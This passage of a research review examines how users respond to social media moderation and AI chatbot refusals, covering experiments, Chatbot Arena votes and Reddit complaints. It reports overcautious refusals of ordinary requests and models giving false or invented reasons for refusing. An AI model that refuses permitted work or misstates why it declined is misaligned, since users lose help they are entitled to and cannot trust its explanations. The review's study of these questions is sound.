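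A much larger field experiment complicates this. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Chen and Yang gave university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet. Access alone had little effect, because few students used it to read blocked political news. When the researchers also gave students a temporary incentive to read foreign news, they kept reading it after the incentive ended, and their knowledge and opinions changed. These students had lived with censorship for years, while Worchel and Arnold took away one message that people were about to receive, so the experiment was not a replication. Reactance may be strongest when the loss is recent and specific, and may fade when people have stopped expecting the freedom.

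Both experiments studied audiences who could know that censorship was happening. The shadowbanning studies are mostly about authors who are unsure whether they have been shadowbanned. The evidence on attitudes in these studies comes from surveys and interviews, which leave cause and effect unclear. Suspecting a shadowban may well make people think less of a platform, but people who already think badly of it will also be quicker to suspect one.

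### The case for secrecy

Suchow and colleagues explain that platforms use shadowbans when they expect people to evade a visible ban. A spammer who learns of a ban can open a new account within minutes, while one who doesn't know may keep posting to nobody. The finding that Twitter's shadowbans fell mostly on bot-like accounts fits this purpose. Suchow and colleagues also excluded accounts less than six months old from their survey to avoid professional spammers and fraudsters, who tend to create new accounts repeatedly.

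A second argument is that if a company explains exactly how it detects violations, people acting in bad faith can use that information to manipulate the system. Several of the 33 moderation professionals in the 2022 workshops behind *Content Moderation Futures* said that platform companies hold this view.

The participants widely agreed that successful moderation is transparent. One researcher said secrecy leaves the published rules vague, so users interpret them differently. A research manager at Meta argued that companies lose useful criticism through secrecy, and wanted them to publish how their systems handle each type of problematic content and ask experts for improvements. An associate professor who was also a moderator warned that when people don't believe a process is fair, "they're just going to undermine it." A product manager at Meta said users don't have to agree with every decision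 but do have to respect how the company reached it.

A data scientist at Twitter suggested that enforcing the rules quickly and consistently could also deter bad actors. A scammer who expects to have three days before anyone reacts will probably think the effort worthwhile.

These replies are convincing about ordinary users, who can't follow a rule they don't understand, but they do little to answer the argument about spammers, who know they are breaking the rules. The evidence is also professional opinion from people the author chose for their expertise and often already knew, especially in industry. Many had worked inside the companies and seen the problem firsthand, but neither they nor the platforms offered a measurement of how much disclosure helps bad actors.

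The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of secrecy. Suchow and colleagues distinguish openness about the process, such as publishing when a platform uses shadowbans, from openness about the outcome, such as telling a particular user that they have been shadowbanned. A platform could publish its policy without alerting individual spammers. The argument about new accounts justifies hiding the outcome from people who are likely to return under another name. It is a poor reason to hide the demotion of a well-known creator's video, since that creator is unlikely to abandon an established audience.

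### Would openness end the suspicion?

None of these studies tested whether giving users more information makes them less suspicious, though many people expect it to help, and the Michigan researchers recommend that platforms communicate better about shadowbanning. Suchow and colleagues propose that a platform could change what users believe beforehand, either by revealing that it uses shadowbans or by stating that it doesn't. In the invented example, persuading the suspicious user that the true rate was 2% would lower her estimate from 66% to 8%. But admitting to shadowbanning without saying how rare it is could make someone who had never thought about it more suspicious.

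Many users still believe that social media companies quietly suppress content, even though the companies have denied it. When TikTok said that it had not changed its algorithm under the new owners, Benjamin Guinaudeau, one of the academics who studied the outage, told NPR that "we can't verify it." More accurate moderation may not help much either. A game designer in the *Content Moderation Futures* workshops observed that it often doesn't make people think the decisions are better.

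Suzor, West and colleagues argue that giving individual users more information is not enough, and that journalists, academics and civil society groups need large-scale, detailed data to check how a whole system behaves. Such data would let outsiders test a company's denials, although the TikTok audit shows that a careless analysis can also lead to false accusations. Researchers could test the effect of notices directly by using the statements of reasons required by the Digital Services Act, which cover demotions too. They could compare how readily users blame a shadowban for a bad week before and after they start receiving these statements.

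## How far does evidence about social media apply to AI answers?

Research on removals and shadowbans studies people who posted something, whereas a chatbot user who gets a refusal has usually asked for something and may react differently. Several researchers and policy groups still treat refusals as a kind of content moderation, but others think the comparison is misleading.

### The case for the comparison

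Within a year of ChatGPT's release, Gahntz (2023), a policy researcher at Mozilla, compared AI content moderation with social media moderation in *AI's Content Moderation Moment is Here*. Gahntz recounts that ChatGPT would write a positive poem about Joe Biden but not about Donald Trump, and that conservatives complained of "woke AI" much as they had complained about social media. Gahntz suggests that AI companies borrow practices from social media, such as publishing how often they reject prompts and why.

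AI companies' written rules are also similar to those of social media companies. *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the policies of 14 AI tools with earlier findings about online communities. Both kinds of company ban much the same material, combine automated filters with human review, and leave users with few options afterwards. The policies of only 5 of the 14 AI tools clearly described an appeal short of legal action, and most of those appeals covered account restrictions, not single blocked requests.

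Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) argue in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* that chatbots act as gatekeepers to information, as social media and search engines do. They think chatbots concentrate this power further, because a search engine lists sources while a chatbot gives one answer, often without sources.

The most detailed case is the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*. In March 2026, the Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical poems about governments and leaders. The models refused 34% of requests about five places that punish criticism of the authorities, such as Thailand and Saudi Arabia, and 14% of requests about five that don't. All the requests came from an Australian address, where no such law applied. A social media company can block a post in one country and leave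 it up elsewhere, but these refusals affected users far outside the countries with the laws.

On the Oversight Board's advice, Meta began telling users when it had removed their posts at a government's request. The Board now wants AI companies to explain refusals just as clearly, by naming the law, company policy or government pressure behind them.

These are mostly arguments about what companies should do. They make a good case that AI companies face the same choices as social media companies, but users may still feel differently about the results.

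### The case against

Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt, of the think tank The Future of Free Speech, argue that chatbots should have looser rules than social media. They reason that people have little control over what appears in their social media feeds, and that posts go out to the public. Chatbot users mostly see what they asked for, so they are unlikely to come across hate speech unless they look for it. Techdirt's *Creativity, Freedom Of Speech & Freedom Of Thought* makes the same distinction between private use and public broadcast. Both sources favor adding context to a controversial answer over refusing to give one.

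We can still learn from social media despite both of these points. In a later report, the same think tank, The Future of Free Speech (2025), presents overcautious chatbots as continuing a trend it first documented on social media. But it applies this criticism only to general-purpose chatbots. People use a customer service bot for a narrow task, and few would feel censored if an airline's chatbot declined to discuss an election.

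In *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Étienne Brown (2026) argues that people value free speech mainly because they want others to hear them. Hiding a post from people's feeds can defeat that purpose as thoroughly as deleting it. But a chatbot user whose request is refused has no audience to lose and can still ask anything. If the refusal infringes a right at all, it is the right to receive information. Brown discusses a 1972 case in which the American government had denied a visa to Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist whom a university had invited to speak. The Supreme Court acknowledged that the denial limited the rights of the people who wanted to listen to him.

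A chatbot company is also withholding its own product's words, whereas a social media company withholds its users' words. American law may treat the two differently. Section 230, a 1996 law, shields websites from liability for what their users post. Its co-author Chris Cox holds that it does not cover what ChatGPT writes, according to Reason's *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (2026). The digital rights group EFF (2026) considers the line unclear between harmful content that comes from the user and content to which the company materially contributed. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) suggests that this uncertainty encourages AI companies to be very careful, and that they can enforce their rules more effectively because they control both the generation and moderation of content.

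Another way to limit the comparison is by topic. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) uses the word "censorship" only for refusals tied to politically sensitive content. This definition is sensible for researchers, but users may also call it censorship when they can't get an answer about something like snake venom.

### The differences that should change users' reactions

Social media moderation restricts a user's own speech, whereas an AI refusal denies the user help. A refusal should therefore feel more like bad service than censorship, and users may doubt the product's usefulness before they doubt the company's motives. The difference is smaller when the user wanted help expressing a view. If an AI refuses to write a protest flyer, the user can still write it herself, but the refusal has made it harder for her to take part in politics.

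Users refused by an AI tool also have less reason to feel at fault than people whose social media posts are removed. People choose the words of their own posts, but an AI tool's output is partly random, and Gao and colleagues point out that users may produce forbidden content without meaning to. False positives could therefore cause more resentment with AI tools than on social media.

A public explanation of why a post was removed can embarrass the person who wrote it, but a refusal in a private chat spares the user this. Privacy also makes some rules harder to justify. For example, a ban on insults protects the people who would have read them, and a user alone with a chatbot may not see whom the ban protects. Chatbot users also can't learn the rules by watching what happens to others, or easily check whether others get the same treatment, so they may be just as likely as social media users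 to form folk theories about why content is withheld. It isn't clear whether privacy makes users' overall reaction milder or harsher.

A user who is refused an answer can rephrase the request at once or open a rival product. Social media posts may be removed hours after they go up, while an AI refusal usually arrives when the user still wants the answer. Gao and colleagues quote the help page of DreamStudio, an image generator, which advises users who are unhappy with a blurred image to try again with a different prompt. Switching is also easier than on social media, where it can mean losing followers. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, note that models differ in which prompts they refuse, so a second chatbot may well answer. Because the lost freedom is easy to restore, reactance should be weaker or shorter, but retrying and leaving should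 be more common. A company can't tell from its own records whether a user gave up or asked a competitor, which will make these responses hard to study.

A chatbot may refuse because it is unable to answer, whereas a platform that takes down a post was clearly able to show it. A chatbot user can therefore assume that the model lacks the knowledge, which should reduce her resentment but also lower her opinion of its competence. This assumption may be wrong even when the model's stated reason supports it. Dai and colleagues asked models to repeat Wikipedia text about social issues, and almost 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length or complexity of the text. One of these refusals concerned an article on the persecution of Uyghurs in China. The article was among the longest in the collection, but GPT-4.1 had repeated longer articles more than 380 times.

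A hidden reasoning trace has no close counterpart on social media. Platforms also keep their ranking methods secret, but a user doesn't need to know how a platform ranked a post to judge whether the post is true. A chatbot user might want the trace to help her judge whether an answer is true. She also still gets her answer, so hiding the trace doesn't stop her from speaking or deny her help. The moderation studies therefore give little reason to expect more or less trust when a company hides the trace. The closest parallel is a summary that the user mistakes for the whole trace, which resembles silent withholding if she later finds out.

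### Five predictions

Moderation research can at best suggest the direction of an effect on chatbot users, not its size, because the people studied were in a different situation, such as bystanders judging a stranger's deleted post.

Prediction 1: A specific reason softens the reaction to a refusal, and a pointer to general rules does not.

This prediction is based on the experiment by Gonçalves and colleagues, in which a specific reason helped mainly with transparency and a link to the guidelines could reduce trust. It is therefore more likely to hold for transparency than for fairness or trust.

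A chatbot's reasons may also be less useful than a moderator's. The Oversight Board warns that a model's explanation is not a reliable account of why it refused. Some models gave a general policy against criticising named leaders as the reason for refusing to write a flyer, then wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump. Users who notice this inconsistency might have preferred to get no reason.

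The prediction fails if people who get a specific reason are as annoyed and distrustful as people who get a bare refusal, or if a link to the usage policy works as well as a specific reason. A fair test would keep the rest of the reply the same, because refusals that give a reason often also offer other help, which could itself soften the reaction.

Prediction 2: Silent withholding costs more trust once users discover it than announced withholding does, and users then blame ordinary failures on it.

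The second half of the prediction follows from how social media users blame shadowbans for ordinary drops in engagement. Chatbot users have no view counts, but the quality of answers varies for many reasons, so a poor answer is just as ambiguous as a drop in views on TikTok. The evidence for the first half is weaker, because no moderation study described so far compared users who discovered a hidden restriction with users whom the platform had told about the same restriction.

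Such a comparison would be the best test if the company withheld the same amount from both groups. It would count against the prediction if trust fell equally in both, or if users who had learned of silent withholding were no more likely than others to blame withholding for a later mistake. Finding that users were content before they learned of it would not count against the prediction.

Prediction 3: Marking some outputs as withheld makes the rest seem more reliable.

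Research on the implied truth effect has found that warnings on some false headlines make readers more inclined to believe the headlines without warnings. A warning is a judgement about accuracy, so readers have some reason to infer that headlines without one are more likely to be true. Chatbot users have a similar reason to trust a chatbot's other answers more when it abstains because it is unsure. A policy refusal gives them no such reason, so if it also increased their trust in other answers, that trust would match the answers' accuracy less well.

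Researchers could test whether seeing refusals makes the remaining answers more believable by showing two groups identical answers and letting only one group also see refusals. The prediction fails if that group finds the answers no more believable than the other group does. Finding them less believable would be stronger evidence against it, and could happen if users take refusals as a sign of incompetence. The researchers would need to measure reliance as well as trust, because users might say the answers seem more reliable and still check them just as often.

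Prediction 4: Users resent withholding more when they read it as a value judgement than when they read it as inability.

This prediction has the least support from social media, because removals never signal inability. The closest finding is that Reddit users responded better to removal messages from bots, perhaps because they took them less personally. Chatbots may still sound judgemental, however. In a linguistic analysis, *'I'm sorry Dave, I'm afraid I can't do that'*, Zappavigna (2025) treats refusals as a form of moral regulation and finds that they tend to raise the stakes despite their apologetic openings.

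To test the prediction, researchers should have the system refuse the same request for different stated reasons, since the requests that models refuse on moral grounds are usually more sensitive than the ones they can't handle. If users resented "I don't know" as much as a moral refusal, or more, that would count against the prediction. Lower ratings of the system's competence would not, because users can think a chatbot is useless without feeling insulted by it.

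Prediction 5: Most users give up or go elsewhere, and a motivated minority works around the block.

Few of the Beijing students in Chen and Yang's experiment read blocked news without an incentive. Many suspicious TikTok users, however, downloaded other apps, and spammers, who have more to gain, open new accounts after a ban. Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt also expect some users to leave when a chatbot refuses their requests, and worry that these users will end up with chatbots that specialise in hateful content.

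The main reason to doubt this prediction is that rephrasing a request to a chatbot takes almost no effort, while getting around a country's internet controls takes some. The prediction fails if most refused users keep trying to get the blocked answer from the same chatbot, or if attempts to get around refusals are spread evenly across users instead of concentrated among a few. Researchers would have to separate these attempts from ordinary clarification. A user who replaces an ambiguous word after a mistaken refusal is correcting a misunderstanding, and counting her would overstate how common circumvention is.

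## How do users judge an AI system that refuses a request?

People generally dislike it when a chatbot refuses a request, but the wording affects how they judge the refusal. In *As an AI Language Model, I Cannot*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) compared a brief denial without a reason with three other styles, which they called factual, diverting and opinionated. One study used requests that the chatbot was technically unable to fulfil, and a second used requests that a policy ruled out. Participants found the brief denial more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally appreciated the diverting style.

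### Five ways to answer the same question

Zheng and colleagues later tested a wider range of responses on 480 people in the United States. Each participant rated eight answers, giving 3,840 ratings of each kind. The questions sounded harmless, such as "How do vaccines work?", but each came with a motive that the participant had to adopt. For the vaccine question, the participant was either a medical student researching an assignment or someone writing a speech that would falsely claim vaccines are harmful.

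The team used GPT-4o to write five responses to every question: a full answer, partial compliance, a refusal with a reason, a redirection and a bare refusal. Some participants got full answers when their motive was harmless and one of the other four responses when it was malicious. The rest got the reverse, to simulate faulty safeguards. Participants rated each response on scales from 1 to 7. The averages below are calculated from the team's regression results.

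| Response | Satisfaction | Transparency | Frustration | Would use again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.52 | 5.35 | 2.30 | 5.49 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 4.41 | 3.41 | 4.28 |
| Refusal with a reason | 2.84 | 4.25 | 4.61 | 3.30 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 3.58 | 4.57 | 3.24 |
| Bare refusal | 2.07 | 2.72 | 5.15 | 2.51 |

Adding a reason to a refusal raised ratings of transparency by 1.53 points but satisfaction by only 0.77. Similarly, in Gonçalves and colleagues' experiment on deleted posts, naming the offence made the decision seem more transparent but not significantly fairer. The refusal finding and Wester and colleagues' result are good support for the prediction that a specific reason softens the reaction to a refusal. Neither of those two experiments tested a link to the usage policy, so whether a link also softens the reaction remains an open question for chatbots.

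Redirection did less well here than the earlier experiment would suggest. Participants found it about as satisfying as a refusal with a reason, but less transparent, possibly because the value of a redirection depends on what it offers. Someone who asks how vaccines work doesn't gain much from a suggestion to read about a safer topic.

All of these questions seemed innocuous, which probably made the refusals look worse than usual. Another question asked for the benefits of a balanced diet, and a chatbot that refused to list them would baffle most people. A refusal to explain how to make a weapon might cause much less frustration. However, the participants were playing a part and didn't need the answers, which may have made the refusals bother them less.

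The study did not measure trust. Its closest measure was whether participants would use the chatbot again, but people might return to a chatbot they distrust because it is convenient.

### Why partial compliance does so well

Users liked partial compliance far more than any other way of withholding content. Compared with a full answer, it lowered satisfaction by 1.41 points and raised frustration by 1.11, while a bare refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points and raised frustration by 2.85. Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance as the best strategy when a system can't tell what the user wants.

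However, the team had instructed GPT-4o to make these partial answers vague without saying that anything was missing. Participants noticed that they were getting less. They rated partial answers 1.34 points lower than full answers for how far the chatbot had complied with the request, and bare refusals 4.18 points lower. But they had no way to tell whether the vagueness came from a rule or from a mediocre chatbot.

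Participants rated partial answers as slightly more transparent than refusals that gave a reason (4.41 vs. 4.25), although only the partial answers were designed to conceal the withholding. Participants were rating how transparent the chatbot *seemed* in deciding what to disclose, and a chatbot that appears to answer seems to be hiding little. A company that used this measure to choose a response style would therefore favor responses that conceal withholding.

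The experiment suggests that people prefer a vague answer to no answer when they don't know the vagueness is deliberate. It can't show how they would rate the same answer if it included a sentence about what was left out, as OpenAI's GPT-5 did with the question about fireworks. That sentence might annoy people by drawing attention to the gap, or please them by sparing them a search for the missing details.

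Zheng and colleagues also gave nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two sets of questions and sorted the responses into the same five types. The models used partial compliance less often than the other ways of withholding. The team then tested six reward models, which score a model's responses during training. These often ranked partial compliance last, and several ranked bare refusals first when the prompt included a malicious motive. A model trained on such scores would learn to refuse in the way users like least. However, all nine models are older than GPT-5, and OpenAI's newer training method rewards safe partial answers.

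### What the user wanted

The participant's motive had almost no effect on the ratings overall, explaining about 2% of the variation in how helpful the responses seemed and practically none of the variation in satisfaction or frustration. How well the response matched expectations explained far more. This finding is less informative than it seems, because participants rated the match and their satisfaction at the same time, and someone who is pleased with an answer is likely to say they expected it.

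Motive did matter a little once the chatbot had refused. According to Zheng and colleagues, people reacted worse to refusals when their motive was malicious. Their own coefficients imply the opposite. In this design, participants who were refused with a malicious motive always belonged to the group whose safeguards worked as intended, and those refused with a harmless motive always belonged to the group whose safeguards misfired. A comparison between them has to include the misfire coefficient too. For satisfaction with a bare refusal, the difference between a malicious and a harmless motive is:

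0.47 (malicious motive) − 0.61 (malicious motive combined with a bare refusal) + 0.80 (no misfire) = 0.66

Participants were about two-thirds of a point more satisfied with a bare refusal when their intent was harmful than when it was benign. The difference was 0.62 points for a refusal with a reason, 0.21 for a redirection and roughly zero for partial compliance. This makes sense, because a person who plans to spread lies about vaccines, unlike a medical student, can see why a chatbot might decline to help.

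Even so, participants with malicious motives were, by the same calculation, almost three points more satisfied with a full answer than with a bare refusal. One scenario involved luring investors into a Ponzi scheme, and the ratings leave out the investors who would be harmed. Ratings like these can help a company decide how to word a refusal, but not whether it should refuse.

### Votes on real requests

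Chatbot Arena is a website that collects real questions from users, unlike the experiments, which used invented ones. A user types a request, sees answers from two models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, leaving out longer conversations so that each vote concerned a single pair of answers.

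Pasch labelled 3,500 responses by hand and used them to train a classifier that sorted the rest. A refusal counted as ethical if the model declined for safety, legal or moral reasons, and as technical if it declined because it lacked information or ability. Responses that gave either kind of warning but still attempted the task counted as disclaimers. The classifier's labels matched the hand labels for 88% of the responses not used in training.

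A win rate is the share of comparisons in which users voted for a given kind of response. Because ties are common, an ordinary answer wins only 36% of the time, so the baseline for the other win rates is 36% rather than 50%. The last column includes only comparisons against an ordinary answer.

| Response | Win | Loss | Tie | Win against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
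| Ethical disclaimer | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Ethical refusals won half as often as technical ones. After Pasch adjusted for which models were competing, response length and how closely the responses matched the prompt, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by about 21. Responses with disclaimers did much better than either kind of refusal, which fits the popularity of partial compliance. Unlike the partial answers in the experiment, these responses included a statement of their limits.

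This fits the prediction that users resent a value judgement more than an admission of inability, but the two kinds of refusal answered different requests, which may also explain the result. If a user asks for today's gold price and one model says it has no access to live data, the other may have made up a number, and a sensible user will sometimes vote for the honest model. If a user asks for an edgy joke, the model that doesn't refuse will probably produce one, so the user has less reason to vote for the refusal.

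The two kinds of refusal may also differ in how much they explain. Pasch's example of a technical refusal gives a specific reason, that the model has no access to real-time data. The example of an ethical refusal, in reply to a question about hacking a computer, is "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request", which gives no reason and passes no judgement. Users could therefore be rating ethical refusals lower partly because they are unexplained, as they do with other unexplained refusals. Neither the analysis of votes nor Zheng and colleagues' experiment compared different stated reasons for refusing the same request.

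People don't much like it when an AI system admits it doesn't know the answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 participants were less satisfied with such refusals than with false answers. They preferred explanations only when refusals were infrequent.

Pasch also found that users penalize refusals less, but still penalize them, when a request is clearly out of bounds. OpenAI's moderation tool, which detects potentially harmful text, had flagged the prompts behind 30% of the ethical refusals. Refusals of these prompts won 11% of the time and lost 43%, compared with 7% and 55% for the others. The unflagged prompts included jokes and questions about cheating in video games, so many of those refusals may have been false positives, which would help explain why they lost more often. Refusals concerning illegal activity won 15% of the time, but those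 concerning sexual or violent content won only 5%. Users may think that models are too prudish about sex and violence, which are common in novels.

Longer ethical refusals won the vote more often, by about 9 percentage points for each standard deviation of length. Refusals that stuck closely to the topic of the prompt also did slightly better. On Reddit, Zhou and colleagues found that longer removal messages were associated with more repeat offending. The two findings are compatible because the votes measured which response people preferred, and a long refusal may contain an alternative the user can use, while a long removal message mostly explains why the user was wrong.

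These votes don't measure trust. Users compared two answers side by side, so they could see what the refusing model had withheld, whereas in everyday use a person sees only the refusal. A vote also records only which answer the user preferred for that request, and a user could vote against a refusal while still thinking the model honest and competent. Pasch also notes that the votes don't show why people chose as they did, and that Arena users may not be typical of the public.

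### Refusals in conversations about mental health

People who vote on or rate a refusal have usually lost very little, but those who rely on a chatbot for emotional support may lose much more. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for emotional support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 6 of the users and 10 of the professionals. Only 13 of the surveyed users had ever had a request refused, and people with strong experiences were probably more likely to volunteer, so the study is useful for describing kinds of reaction but can't show how common they are.

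Several users felt that a refusal changed their relationship with the chatbot. One said he felt as if he was losing a friend. Another was refused help during an online conflict and felt "kind of betrayed", though he knew he was dealing with a machine and its safety rules. A third was chatting about how alcohol made him more tired as he got older, and the chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice. The refusal suggested surveillance to him. He wondered what the company would do with the things he had told it, and he no longer thought the chatbot was on his side. His reaction is closer to a loss of trust than anything in the larger studies, because it concerns the system's good faith as well as its usefulness.

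Users distinguished hard refusals, which say plainly that the chatbot can't help, from soft ones, which steer the conversation elsewhere. Hard refusals made some users feel ashamed, as though they had said something inappropriate. One woman still preferred them because "they're easy to identify." She thought soft refusals were gentler for newcomers, but that regular users learn to recognise the stock phrases and then start to doubt the rest of what the chatbot writes. This is only one person's opinion, but it suggests that partial compliance, which succeeded in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, may irritate users or lose their trust once they recognise it. The experiment couldn't test this because each participant saw only one partial answer.

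Redirections often consisted of advice to see a doctor or call a crisis line. The man who had mentioned alcohol found this infantilising because it told him something he already knew. A disabled woman said that suggestions to take a walk outside ignored her circumstances, and she avoided the American crisis line 988 because she feared for her privacy. Yet one user, who lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, was angry at the time but later decided that the chatbot had been right to send him to get help. Advice is worth more to people who can act on it and haven't already thought of it, which helps explain these different reactions.

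The professionals mostly supported referring people to human care. A depressed person might conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me", but they thought letting a chatbot handle a crisis was riskier. One pointed out that a therapist who has to break a client's confidence can try to repair the relationship afterwards, which a chatbot may not be able to do. In the survey, professionals gave a set of refusals an average rating of 4.07 on a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful), and users gave them 3.64. With so few people, the gap could easily be chance. Both averages are close to neutral, even though Tang and colleagues drew the scenarios from news reports and Reddit posts, which mostly describe bad experiences.

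Users wanted the chatbot to ask what they meant before refusing, and to explain its limits before they confided in it. They also preferred refusals that blamed the system. One user praised the companion app Replika for saying that it was still learning how to talk about a topic. This fits the prediction that inability causes less resentment than judgement. But following this preference could lead a company to give a false explanation, such as saying the system is still learning when the real reason for the refusal is a rule. A company could avoid blaming the user without inventing a reason, for instance by saying that it restricts the topic for everyone because its models make mistakes.

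### Complaints about filters

Gao and colleagues also studied what people say about refusals unprompted. They analysed 130 Reddit posts about blocked creative work, such as stories and pictures, along with 3,839 comments on those posts. The discussions covered six tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini and the image generator Midjourney. Because the team searched for words such as "censor", "ban" and "refuse", the sample is bound to be full of complaints and can't show how satisfied the average user is.

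For three of the six tools, however, users welcomed blocks on malicious content. One person was glad that OpenAI stopped people from making fake sexual images, which could be used as false evidence of adultery. As with the flagged prompts in Chatbot Arena, people accepted a refusal more readily when they could see whom it protected.

Users complained mainly about false positives, inconsistency and filters that ignored context. An image generator rejected "headshot", apparently because the word can refer to a shooting as well as a portrait. Another refused to make a wedding picture of Batman and Catwoman but allowed one with two other superheroes. Writers of horror and fantasy objected that a filter treated fictional violence as real, and some pointed out that network television shows the same material.

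Some of these users reacted by withdrawing. One had received so many unwarranted warnings from ChatGPT's image generator that they held back ideas for fear of setting off another, and they eventually stopped using the tool. Zhou and colleagues inferred this sort of self-censorship on Reddit from falling numbers of posts, whereas this user described it directly. It is hard for a company to detect because its records don't show requests that users thought of but never typed.

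Many users did not understand why a request had failed. Some got only a generic notice that they had broken the content policy. Others asked the chatbot for its reasons and got nonsensical answers. When ChatGPT blocked one of four pencil sketches of foxes, it told the user that it didn't know why. Another user had worked out that ChatGPT can't see what triggered the filter and "will just make up something based on the prompt." The experiments that found benefits from explanations gave participants short, clear reasons that they had no cause to doubt. People who have caught a chatbot inventing a reason may trust the next one less, even if it is true.

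Users without a believable explanation for a refusal came up with their own. One suspected that ChatGPT treated people differently based on their past behavior, because it kept refusing requests from friends who were always trying to break it. These guesses are much like folk theories about shadowbanning.

### Refusals that look like political censorship

A blocked political request can make a user suspect the company's motives, whereas a blocked picture of a superhero is merely annoying. One user in Gao and colleagues' sample couldn't use the names of Elon Musk or the podcaster Joe Rogan in an image prompt, although other famous names worked, and concluded that the developers were "letting their personal bias get in the way." An erratic filter could have produced the same pattern, and users often reported that near-identical requests got different results. But someone who already thinks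 that technology companies are biased will find bias the more likely explanation, much as distrustful social media users blame shadowbans. The Pew surveys suggest that many Americans, and nearly all Republicans, already believe something like this about social media companies.

A Gemini user, by contrast, complained after refusals on political and historical topics that strict filtering kept Gemini from engaging with a wide range of subjects and made it less useful. This is a complaint about poor service, which should be the more common reaction if people mainly see a refusal as a denial of help. Two comments can't settle which reaction is more common, but they show that a political refusal doesn't automatically lead to an accusation of censorship. The reactions may differ because the first user saw that some names worked and others didn't, which looks like favouritism, while the Gemini user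 saw a filter that seemed to restrict everything.

Most other evidence on political refusals counts how often they happen. Gao and colleagues mention that ChatGPT refused over 250,000 requests for images of American political campaigns before the 2024 election. Models developed in China, such as DeepSeek's, refuse political questions much more often than models from elsewhere, though the gap is smaller for less sensitive questions. The Oversight Board's test of flyers and poems also counted refusals. These counts show how likely users are to encounter a refusal, but not how they judge it. Some users who were refused election images may have been angry, while others may have been relieved that nobody else could make fake ones either.

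In the moderation experiment by Gonçalves and colleagues, people who agreed with a post thought its removal was less fair. A candidate's supporters will probably be angrier about a refusal to praise that candidate than about a refusal to praise the opponent. If so, a rule that covers all candidates equally should cause less suspicion than one that covers only some, as long as users can tell it covers everyone. Researchers could test this by giving supporters of rival parties the same refusal about each side and telling only some of them that the rule applies to both.

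Chatbot users can test for political bias themselves more easily than users who suspect a shadowban can check for one. In 2023, conservatives asked ChatGPT for a poem about Joe Biden and then one about Donald Trump, a test that takes about a minute. A single pair of requests is weak evidence, because a model may answer the same request differently on another try. But the two replies fit in one screenshot, and people who see it can't tell how many other pairs showed no difference in treatment.

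DeepSeek's refusals differ because they protect a government, and no balancing refusal would make them look neutral. Users outside China can ask another chatbot the same question and compare the answers, so they should find the censorship easy to recognise and avoid. Users in China have fewer alternatives, and if they resemble the Beijing students who ignored free access to blocked news, many may not look for them. None of the studies in this section measured either group's reactions. The models developed in China also gave shorter and less accurate answers to political questions, and a user who receives such an answer may never realise that anything is wrong with it.

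## Do refusals change how much users trust the answers they do get?

A refusal may annoy the user, but it can also be evidence about the system's other answers. In the earlier example of a system that would get 70 of 100 questions right, all 20 answers it withheld by abstaining would have been wrong. A real system will sometimes withhold correct answers too, so suppose instead that 15 of the 20 would have been wrong and 5 right. The table compares this system with two that refuse for policy reasons.

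| Why the system declines 20 questions | Right answers withheld | Right answers given | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is unsure | 5 | 65 of 80 | 81% |
| A rule unrelated to difficulty | 14 | 56 of 80 | 70% |
| A rule covering an easy subject | 18 | 52 of 80 | 65% |

Withholding answers raises the accuracy of the remaining ones only if the system would have got fewer than 70% of the withheld questions right. It can lower accuracy if the withheld questions are mostly easy ones. The original filter on Claude Fable 5, for example, caught almost all biology questions, many of which were presumably easy for the model.

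These differences are large enough to change what a sensible user does. If acting on a wrong answer harms her three times as much as acting on a right one helps her, acting without checking is worthwhile only when more than 75% of the answers are right. She should therefore act on the abstaining system's answers and check the others. If she can't tell whether the system was unsure or was following an unrelated rule, and thinks the two equally likely, her best estimate is that about 76% of the answers are right. That is barely enough to justify skipping the check, and it depends on her guess about why the system declined.

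Real models can also refuse answerable questions much more often than in this example. Nahar and colleagues cite a benchmark on which a version of Llama 3.1, a 2024 model from Meta, had the lowest rate of false answers but refused 57% of the questions that had an answer.

### The implied truth effect

The prediction that withholding some outputs makes the rest seem more reliable comes from research on fake news. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) studied the warnings that Facebook began attaching to disputed headlines after the 2016 American election. Fact-checkers can't check everything, so a headline without a warning may have been approved or never checked. The researchers used Bayes' rule to show that a rational reader should believe such headlines somewhat more than if no headlines carried warnings.

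An invented example shows why. A reader thinks that 50 of 100 headlines are true, and that fact-checkers have examined half of the true ones and half of the false ones without making any mistakes. If they put warnings only on the false headlines they examined, 75 headlines have no warning. Of those, 50 are true, so the reader's confidence in each should rise from 50% to 67%. If the fact-checkers also label the true headlines they examined, 25 of the 50 unlabeled headlines are true, so her confidence in each of those should stay at 50%.

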